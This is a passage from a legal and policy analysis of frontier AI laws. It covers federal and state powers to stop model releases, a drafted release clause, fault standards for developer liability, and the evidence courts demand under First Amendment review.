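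SB 53 avoids the risk of an agency restraining speech, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. The drawback is that a recommendation that is already a year old may have to wait for another legislative session. California's choice also fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found in state bills up to June 2026, in which the most demanding proposals failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

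### Two federal plans for stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a power to block models, but they divide the work between officials and judges in nearly opposite ways.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
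2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which is renewable with new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. The judge may overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

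Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can bring 10 years in prison. The bill has several of the protections that *Thomas* approved, including written reasons and deadlines. But it reverses the arrangement in *Freedman*, because the developer has to sue and the judge gives the government the benefit of the doubt.

The rule on provisional orders is even weaker. No court may review one until a final order replaces it, except on a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer's claim that a particular order punished it for criticizing the president does not clearly fit that exception. If the Secretary lets the order lapse without issuing a final one, the text does not provide for later review.

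The definition of "imminent" adds to the problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already any foreseeable and material risk of such harm. A Secretary could argue that any model posing such a risk today poses a "present" one. The word "imminent" would then place little limit on the emergency power.

Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm that meets SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'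 approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to evaluators, and would have to consider how much the order would hurt the developer, users and the public.

This is close to what *Freedman* requires, and the bill would be easier than the other one to defend against a prior restraint claim. Safety advocates object that it protects developers too much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge does not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, even though the bill would displace state laws on the subject.

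Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency but also wants to prevent abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that some AI accidents would be impossible to undo, so the government has to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

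*Freedman* allows a brief restraint before the judge rules, which leaves room for a compromise. Anthropic (2026) listed this option in its *Advanced AI Framework*, suggesting that in an imminent emergency an agency could impose a temporary remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### A release clause with safeguards

The sample bill's release clause barred a developer from offering a model that failed a test until it had effective safeguards. With an agency and the procedures above, it might read:

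> (a) If a test shows that a model can cause mass casualties or materially help a person do so, the developer shall notify the state AI office. The developer shall not offer the model to the public until its safeguards meet the office's standards or, before the office has adopted any, the developer's own published policy.
>
> (b) The office shall adopt standards by public rulemaking within one year. The standards shall be specific enough that a developer can determine for itself whether it meets them. A developer that meets them needs no approval.
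>
> (c) If the office has evidence that a developer is violating paragraph (a), it may order the developer, with written reasons, to stop offering the model for up to 14 days. The order then ends unless a court has extended it, and any extension ends after 60 days unless the court has decided the case for the office. The office may not repeat an order without new evidence.
>
> (d) In court, the office has the burden of proof and the judge shall not defer to it.
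>
> (e) The office shall not consider the viewpoints in a model's output, or anything the developer has said about the office or this act.

Paragraph (b) keeps the law from becoming a licensing scheme. A developer checks its own model against a published standard, such as the share of expert attacks that the model's filters must stop, and releases the model without waiting for official approval. Specific standards also address the concern about official discretion in *Lakewood*, because they leave officials little room to favor a friendly company.

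The periods in paragraph (c) come from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), in which customs agents seized allegedly obscene pictures from a traveler. The Supreme Court upheld the customs law by reading it to require the government to go to court within 14 days and finish the case within 60 more. Paragraph (c) is slightly stricter because the office must get a judge's agreement, not just file suit, within the 14 days. A judge may find it hard to rule that quickly when the evidence is a classified test of a pathogen model.

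The clause still has two weak points. *Freedman* allows a temporary restraint that preserves the status quo, but an order against a model that people already use changes the status quo. Good procedures also do not determine whether the underlying rule is content-based. If a model fails the standard because of the advice it gives, the rule may have to survive strict scrutiny.

### Delay and political control

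Delegation postpones the hardest decisions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the new Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, with no budget and no special authority to hire experts. An earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for an existing federal AI center. The new office would have 180 days to find staff and write most of its rules. The sample bill reduces the harm from a slow start by using the developer's own policy until the standards are ready, but a developer with a weak policy would have weak duties until then.

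No procedure can retrieve model weights once a developer has posted them online, so for open models, the duty not to release in paragraph (a) matters far more than the stop order in paragraph (c).

Political control is a separate worry, and it became real in June 2026, when the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off access to both. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that a jailbreak prompted the controls and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Anthropic disputed the security concerns, according to *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026). *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government soon faced a lawsuit over the restrictions.

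The administration did this with powers it already had, so refusing to create a new agency does not keep politics out. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit those powers by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic's draft also bars other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino says it leaves export controls in place. If he is right, an administration that lost in court under the draft could try to use those controls as it did in June.

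Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president, would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. A state can instead create a board and divide the appointments, as SB 1047 did, so that no one politician controls it. But a board takes longer to agree than a single official, so the legislature might have the board write the standards and let its director issue the 14-day order.

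## Requiring knowledge or recklessness before a developer is liable

The sample bill tells a developer what to do and gives an agency a way to stop a dangerous release. It does not yet say who pays if people die anyway. A legislator might add this:

> A developer is liable for any mass-casualty harm that its model causes or helps a person to cause.

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm its model caused, however careful it had been. A challenger would object that a company afraid of paying for innocent mistakes will also hold back lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For example, a developer might make its model refuse every question about toxic chemicals, including one from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. The developer would pay for a rare disaster, while the parent would get most of the benefit of a good answer.

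Courts have limited this effect by requiring scienter, the state of mind a law requires for liability.

### From booksellers to threats

The line of cases starts with *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold uses against output rules. The Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller who did not know what was in a book. But it said prosecutors could use circumstantial evidence to prove that he knew, without a witness who saw him reading the book. It also left open whether a state could sometimes require a bookseller to investigate.

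In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the same concern to private lawsuits. The newspaper had printed a civil rights advertisement with several errors, including the number of times police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. An Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner who supervised the police. The Court reversed, holding that a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A state therefore cannot avoid the First Amendment by leaving enforcement to private plaintiffs. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also treats the threat of civil damages, like regulation, as a danger to speech.

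In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court set a lower standard for private individuals who sue for defamation. A magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist. States could choose their own standard as long as they required some fault, so they could let a plaintiff recover actual losses by proving negligence. Punitive damages still required knowledge or recklessness.

The latest major case is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which the Harvard Law Review analyzed in a comment of the same name. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician, Coles Whalen, who feared for her life and canceled performances. Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to show that Counterman was at least reckless about whether they would be seen as threatening. Justice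 Kagan reasoned that people might otherwise stay silent for fear of misjudging their own words, a mistaken verdict or the cost of a trial.

Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for threats in general, while Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have kept Colorado's test because the definition of a threat is already narrow. A state could use Barrett's reasoning to defend a negligence rule for a narrow class of AI disasters, but only Justice Thomas joined her dissent.

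### Four levels of fault

Suppose that a model coaches an intruder through shutting down a hospital's network, and patients die. Whether the developer has to pay depends on the standard:

- Under strict liability, it pays even if it tested the model thoroughly and could not have foreseen the attack.
- Under negligence, it pays if a reasonably careful developer would have found and fixed the problem.
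- Under recklessness, it pays if it was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and released the model anyway.
- Under actual knowledge, it pays only if it knew.

Under the last standard, the law must also specify what the developer has to know. It could require knowledge that the model can help someone attack a hospital, or that a particular user was planning to attack one. A developer can learn the first by testing the model, but it will rarely know the second, so a catastrophic risk law that required knowledge of the user's plan would almost never apply. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for example, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

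Critics also object to strict liability on grounds other than the First Amendment. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts would see the harm from AI but miss much of its benefit. Developers might then withhold systems that do far more good than harm.

### Whether these rules apply to AI

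If model outputs are not protected speech, as Salib argues, the First Amendment sets no minimum level of fault and a legislature could choose strict liability. Navaroli (2026) wrote in July in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that courts had not yet given definitive guidance on whether outputs are protected.

If outputs are speech, a developer might get more protection than a scienter requirement provides. *Smith* and *Counterman* were criminal cases, and *Sullivan* and *Gertz* were defamation cases. When people have sued over physical injuries they blamed on a book, film or game, judges have often dismissed the case outright. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes how the chatbot company Character.AI relied on those decisions in its defense.

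In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts and that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be similar. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while a model that steers a drone is closer to the chart.

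It is also unclear whose state of mind counts, since nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge applied the *Sullivan* and *Gertz* standards and found neither negligence nor recklessness. She reasoned that blaming OpenAI simply for releasing a model that can make mistakes would amount to strict liability.

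### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Two days after the Georgia decision, federal judge Anne Conway took a different approach in Florida's Character.AI case. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

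Conway let the companies assert their users' rights, much as the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers. But Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage" (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The companies had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why the comparison was valid. Conway did not rule that outputs are unprotected, and the companies could have raised the issue again with more evidence.

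She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She let the negligence claim proceed because the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks it plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. But he notes that the companies gave up some of their best arguments by relying on users' rights instead of claiming the words as their own. That choice may have let them keep denying that they were publishers in any defamation suit.

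Character.AI, with FIRE's support, asked to appeal immediately but was denied, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case. In April it gave them more time to request a final order or reopen the case. A June 11 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) dealt only with a law firm's claim to a share of the fees. No appeals court has reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

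The next ruling may come in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. The widow of a man killed in the shooting says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Fault standards in AI bills and statutes

Legislators have chosen very different standards for AI.

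| Law or bill | Key wording or rule | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's AI nudification ban (in force) | Does not require that the provider knew what the user was doing | None |
| Illinois SB 3502 (introduced in February 2026) | "Defective design" or inadequate warnings | Depends on the product liability test |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Reasonable care" | Negligence |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Exempts false statements about risk that are reasonable and made "in good faith" | Roughly negligence for false statements, none stated for a missed report |
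| Illinois SB 3444 (back in committee since May 2026) | No liability unless the developer "intentionally or recklessly" caused the harm | Recklessness |
| Texas's AI governance act (in force) | Bars systems that "intentionally" aim to encourage violence or crime | Purpose |

The frontier laws in force or about to take effect mostly penalize developers for missing documents and reports, not for harm. Like SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 gives victims no right to sue under the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. People harmed by a model therefore have to rely on ordinary state negligence and product liability law. California made such suits slightly easier with AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

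The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for a disaster caused by ordinary negligence, but only if the developer had published both a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's recklessness standard resembles the one in *Counterman*. PPC Land reports in *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) that OpenAI supported the bill.

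The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* (2026) takes the opposite approach, describing product liability claims against developers for poor design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. If courts follow Conway, such claims will be stronger when they concern a missing shutdown control than when they concern a chatbot's explanation of chemistry.

### When it pays not to test

A scienter requirement can discourage a company from looking for danger. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. A $5 million test would reveal the danger, and the company could then fix it at almost no cost. Assume courts always find the facts correctly and the company can pay any damages.

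| Liability rule | Cost if the company tests and fixes the model | Expected cost if it does not test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $20 million | Test |
| Negligence | $5 million | $20 million | Test |
| Recklessness, if the company suspects the danger | $5 million | $20 million | Test |
| Recklessness, if it suspects nothing | $5 million | $0 | Don't test |
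| Actual knowledge | $5 million | $0 | Don't test |

Under negligence, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a $5 million test would prevent an expected loss of $20 million, a company that skips the test is at fault.

Under an actual-knowledge rule, skipping the test saves the company $5 million and keeps it from gaining the knowledge that would make it liable. The public bears the expected loss of $20 million. Testing the model and then releasing it without a fix would be the company's worst choice, at an expected cost of $25 million.

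Recklessness falls between the two because it depends on what the company already suspects. If an engineer has warned that the last model nearly passed a hacking test, skipping the next test may be conscious disregard of the risk. Victims would have to prove that someone suspected the danger. If they have a 25% chance of proving it, the company's expected liability is 0.25 × $20 million = $5 million, the same as the cost of the test. If the chance is lower, skipping the test is cheaper. A company might therefore discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing.

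*Garcia* shows how safety research can become evidence against a company. One claim accused Google of aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing, and Florida law required actual knowledge for that claim. Conway found that knowledge plausible partly because Google employees had researched the dangers of the company's models. Goldman points out that Conway could not, at that stage, consider evidence of what Google later did about those dangers. A cautious lawyer might conclude that Google should have done less research.

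The Supreme Court acknowledged a similar problem in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a defamation case. It held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth of what it published, and admitted that this test might put "a premium on ignorance". The Court accepted that drawback to protect debate about public affairs. A legislature may be less willing to accept it when ignorance could lead to mass casualties.

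A negligence standard would not always solve the problem either. If the company has only $200 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $4 million (0.02 × $200 million). It would save money by skipping the test.

### Four repairs

The sample bill already makes testing a separate duty, so a company that skips a test breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. The penalty must make skipping a test more expensive than running it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not persuade a company to spend $5 million on a test. If the attorney general catches half of all violations, the penalty for skipping that test has to exceed $10 million.

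A duty to test does little to strengthen the objection that the law chills speech, because the penalty does not depend on the model's output. *Smith v. California* also left room for some duties to investigate. But a duty to test for every possible harm would be like requiring a bookseller to read every book, so the law should name a few dangerous abilities that developers must test for.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court counted willful blindness as knowledge. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as knowledge of the rival's patent because the company believed there was a high probability that a patent existed and deliberately avoided confirming it.

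Speech cases also support the rule against deliberately avoiding knowledge. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court upheld a defamation verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had avoided interviewing a key witness and listening to a tape that might have disproved its story. Adding the rule therefore revives little of the objection that liability would chill speech, but the rule doesn't cover a company that never suspected anything. The law should also define the relevant fact as what the model can do, because a company may think it highly probable that its model can attack a hospital while putting the chance of an actual attack at 2%.

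One engineer may know that a model can find security flaws, while another knows that its filters don't work. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. Under that rule, the developer would count as knowing both facts even if the engineers never spoke to each other.

Pooling knowledge across a company brings back the objection that liability chills lawful speech, and *Sullivan* is the main obstacle to pooling. The *Times* had stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind. A developer stores millions of conversations, and if the law treated it as knowing what is in all of them, it might restrict lawful answers to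 be safe. A narrower rule would count only what the people responsible for testing, security and release know, including warnings they receive from other staff.

A law could presume that a developer knows about a danger once it receives an incident report. A developer that learns its model helped someone attack a hospital cannot easily claim ignorance about the next attack. But if any complaint creates the presumption, a rival or an activist can file one about lawful material, and the developer may block the material because that is cheaper than investigating. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made taxpayers prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government. It reasoned that people who have the burden of proof will avoid lawful speech that is close to being unlawful.

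This repair restores the most of the chilling effect on speech if the presumption is automatic. A safer version requires the company to investigate credible reports and counts an unexplained failure to do so as evidence of recklessness. This rule should apply whenever the company discovers an incident, whether or not it reports the incident to the state. Otherwise a company could protect itself by not reporting.

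### A liability clause for the sample bill

With these repairs, the clause might read:

> (a) A developer is liable for deaths, injuries and property damage in a mass-casualty incident if (1) its model caused the incident or materially helped a person cause it, and (2) the developer used or offered the model knowing that it had that ability or consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it did.
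>
> (b) A developer knows what the people responsible for testing, securing or releasing its models know. It also knows of an ability that those people believed was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming.
>
> (c) A developer that receives a credible report of such an ability, or discovers an incident that suggests one, shall investigate within 30 days. A court may treat an unexplained failure to investigate as evidence of conscious disregard.
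>
> (d) A developer that skips a test this act requires shall pay a civil penalty of ten times what the test would have cost, whether or not anyone is harmed.
>
> (e) This section does not limit liability under any other law.

Paragraph (a) replaces strict liability with *Counterman*'s standard. The phrase "that ability" means the developer has to know about the model, not about a particular user's plans.

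Paragraph (b) does not attribute to the company everything that anyone there knows, so managers still have some reason to keep bad news from the release team. The whistleblower channels in laws like SB 53 would help.

Paragraph (c) leaves the burden of proof on the victim. A company that investigates and finds nothing wrong can keep offering the model.

Paragraph (d) covers companies that suspect nothing. In the worked example, the penalty would be $50 million, so testing would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught were above 10%.

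Unlike SB 3444, paragraph (e) keeps negligence claims available. Victims can use that lower standard if courts decide that outputs are not speech. If courts instead treat outputs as speech and limit negligence claims, victims can still try to prove recklessness under paragraph (a).

The main legal risk is that courts may require more than recklessness. *Counterman* set that standard for threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. Instructions for building a weapon may be protected, and requiring knowledge or recklessness does not by itself make a content-based law neutral. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few AI developers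 would concede that they intend criminal use of their models, and most try to prevent it.

The state has a stronger case when the model itself carries out the attack, because liability then depends less on ideas the model conveyed to a reader. For a model that only gives advice, a court might require actual knowledge or even intent. The testing penalty in paragraph (d) would then matter more, because without it a developer could again save money by not testing.

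## Building the findings and evidence a court will ask for

Every clause of the sample bill depends on the claim that an AI model could cause mass casualties or help a person cause them. A company that sues will demand proof, and the state will have to supply it before any such disaster has happened. If the company asks for a preliminary injunction, the state may have to supply that proof quickly.

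A legislature builds a legislative record of evidence from hearings, studies and reports. It often summarizes the main points in findings at the start of the statute. How much proof a court expects depends on the test it applies.

| Test | What the government must show about the harm | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | A harm that is potentially real, not purely hypothetical | *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) |
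| *Central Hudson* | A real harm, which the law will materially reduce | *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) |
| Intermediate scrutiny of a content-neutral law | A reasonable prediction based on substantial evidence | *Turner II* (1997) |
| Strict scrutiny | An actual problem that the state cannot solve without restricting speech | *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) |

### Predictions the Supreme Court accepted

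*Turner II* was the Supreme Court's second decision in the cable television case. Congress had predicted that many local stations would decline or fail if cable companies could refuse to carry them. After the Court sent the case back in 1994, the parties spent 18 months adding to the evidence from three years of congressional hearings, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages.

The evidence was mixed. By the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year. But in the period without a carriage rule, only 31 stations had gone off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and about 263 new ones had started. The U.S. Supreme Court said its job was to decide only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right. It added that Congress "is under no obligation to wait until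 the entire harm occurs".

The Court accepted testimony from broadcasters who stood to gain from the law. It also used evidence from after the law passed to confirm that Congress's prediction had been reasonable. A state defending an AI law could therefore cite incidents that happened after enactment, but it would be unwise to count on having 18 months to gather that evidence.

Much of the record in *Turner II* concerned the law's burden on cable companies, a subject legislators can easily overlook. About 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to carry local stations. An AI bill's sponsors could ask developers, under oath, what their safety tests cost and how long the tests delay a release.

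Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, agreed that judges should defer to Congress's predictions, but thought judges still have an independent duty to examine the interests behind a law.

*Humanitarian Law Project* shows how much a finding on the disputed point can help. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two foreign terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. They argued that peaceful help would not further terrorism, but Congress had already found that "any contribution to such an organization facilitates that conduct". A State Department official explained in an affidavit that the groups do not keep their charitable and violent work separate, and that outside support frees up resources for violence.

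Three dissenters thought the government had not made a strong enough showing. The majority in U.S. Supreme Court (2010) replied that the law was preventive, and that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". But the majority also relied on Congress's care in defining the banned help narrowly and exempting medicine and religious materials. It added that it was not approving limits on independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists.

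For AI, the usual dispute is whether a model that does well on a test would make a real attack easier. A finding that AI "may be dangerous" does not address that question.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that China was unlikely to demand Americans' data from the company because it had better ways to get it. The Court upheld the law without requiring proof that China had already used TikTok this way. It found the government's prediction reasonable because China had spent years collecting data on Americans.

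The record also helped the law survive a dispute about its purpose. The government was also concerned that China might secretly manipulate the videos people saw, and TikTok said this reason was content-based. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone, partly because a House committee report had dealt overwhelmingly with that issue.

The government had also submitted classified evidence, but the Court used only the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". A state that relies on confidential tests of pathogen knowledge should therefore prepare a version of that evidence that the developer's lawyers can see and answer.

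### Proof that fell short

The Florida rule challenged in *Edenfield* barred accountants from calling or visiting business owners uninvited to offer their services. The state said that such visits could lead to fraud and compromise an accountant's independence. Its main evidence was an affidavit giving the opinion of a former chairman of the state accountancy board. It offered no studies and no examples of harmed clients. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to those visits, 8–1, because a state restricting commercial speech cannot rely on "mere speculation or conjecture".

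In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims to seek their business. The state bar had a 106-page summary of a two-year study, with survey results and complaints from the public. The dissenters criticized the study's methods, but the majority did not insist on perfect research. Drafters of a disclosure clause should plan to meet this standard, because courts used the same *Central Hudson* test in *Sanchez* and *xAI v. Bonta*.

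Strict scrutiny requires much stronger evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited psychological studies to defend its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court objected that nearly all of the studies showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were small. One of the state's experts admitted finding similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Another study had measured aggression by whether children completed "explo_e" as "explode" or "explore".

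California argued that its legislature could act on a prediction, as Congress had in the cable case. The Court answered that it had deferred to Congress there in reviewing a content-neutral law under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty. *High Court's Brown v. EMA Message* (Smith and Fallow, 2011) describes "remarkable variation" in how First Amendment cases treat the government's factual claims. Smith had argued the case for the video game industry.

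The same AI study could therefore be enough to support a duty to guard model weights but not a ban on advice. *Humanitarian Law Project* is an exception because the Court applied a demanding standard and still deferred to the government on the facts.

### Whether states get the same deference as Congress

States probably get about as much deference as Congress on ordinary facts. *Turner II* deferred to Congress partly because a legislature can gather and weigh more data than a court, which is also true of state legislatures. In *Brown*, California was denied deference because its law was content-based, not because a state had passed it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, 6–3, under intermediate scrutiny, although the challengers argued that filtering software would restrict less speech.

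A state does not need to do all its own research. In *Renton*, the Court let the city rely on Seattle's experience with adult cinemas. A small state could use California's hearings if its legislators actually consider them and the evidence fits their bill.

States have a weaker claim to the deference the Court showed in *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok*. The ABA Journal links the deference in *TikTok* to the Court's emphasis on national security and foreign policy. States do not run foreign policy, and most state legislators receive no intelligence briefings. A state could ask a federal agency for an affidavit like the State Department's. But the Justice Department has already joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, so federal officials may prefer to help the challenger.

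A state also cannot justify restricting speech just by declaring that the speech is harmful. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court reversed a newspaper's conviction for reporting on a confidential inquiry into a judge. Virginia's legislature had decided that such reports endangered the justice system, but the Court said that deference to a legislative finding "cannot limit judicial inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake".

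### When the record helps the challenger

Vermont lost *Sorrell* partly because its own findings showed that it wanted to weaken the drug companies' side of the debate. The legislature had written that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the marketplace of ideas about medicines was often one-sided. The state could not dismiss these findings as one legislator's opinion because they were part of the act.

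A bill that requires developers to secure their model weights could have the same problem if its findings include complaints that chatbots spread vaccine misinformation. Those complaints don't help justify a security requirement, and they belong in a separate bill, if in any.

Statements by outsiders do less damage than statements by legislators. In challenging California's training-data law, xAI quoted a complaint about biased data. The complaint came from the California Labor Federation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and Judge Bernal would not attribute it to the legislature. Committee staff can preserve this defense by clearly attributing arguments to the supporters who made them. A sponsor who repeats those arguments in a floor speech weakens it.

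Bernal also said that "consumer curiosity" is generally not a good enough reason for a disclosure law. Findings should therefore explain what people will do with the information. For example, a hospital might use a developer's test results to decide whether a model is safe to connect to its network.

A record can also fail if it lacks evidence for one of the state's aims. In *Sanchez*, the climate disclosure case, business groups attacked California's record from the start. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) asserted in a heading that there was no record of actual deception, and the Chamber's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) added that the laws had "no meaningful emissions benefit".

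The Ninth Circuit agreed with much of this. California had said it wanted to prevent misleading environmental claims, but according to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. The state had pointed to companies that used green branding while lobbying against climate laws, but the court did not consider that inherently misleading.

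Each rule in a statute needs its own evidence. According to WilmerHale, the court credited studies showing that mandatory reports on companies' direct emissions and purchased energy cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. California had no relevant evidence that supply-chain reports did the same. The supply-chain rule also faced strict scrutiny, so evidence might not have been enough to uphold it.

Evidence supporting an AI disclosure law would show that publication changes what developers do. A legislature could ask whether companies tested more or improved their security after SB 53 made them publish their policies. It should also avoid claiming that developers mislead the public about safety unless it has several examples.

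### The evidence on catastrophic AI risk

SB 53's findings are the obvious starting point for a drafter. California's legislature found that carelessly built advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited its own hearings and a June 2025 report by Governor Newsom's expert working group. It also found that developers already publish safety frameworks, but not all of them report enough. That last finding supports the sample bill's disclosure clause well because it identifies a gap in public information. The findings on danger are conclusions without numbers, so a state would need the underlying reports to defend a testing or security duty.

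The best experiment on biological weapons is unhelpful to the state's case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups. Both groups worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

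A challenger would quote that result first. The state could reply that the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and that the researchers estimated the group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range for that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many people as took part. The models used dated from mid-2025, so a court can learn little from the result about the much stronger models now on sale.

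This trial supports the sample bill's testing duty, because it shows that people can measure this kind of help safely and that nobody should guess the answer. It gives weaker support to the clause that bars a model's release because of the advice the model gives. If a court applied strict scrutiny to that clause, it would probably call the trial "ambiguous proof", as the Supreme Court called California's video game studies.

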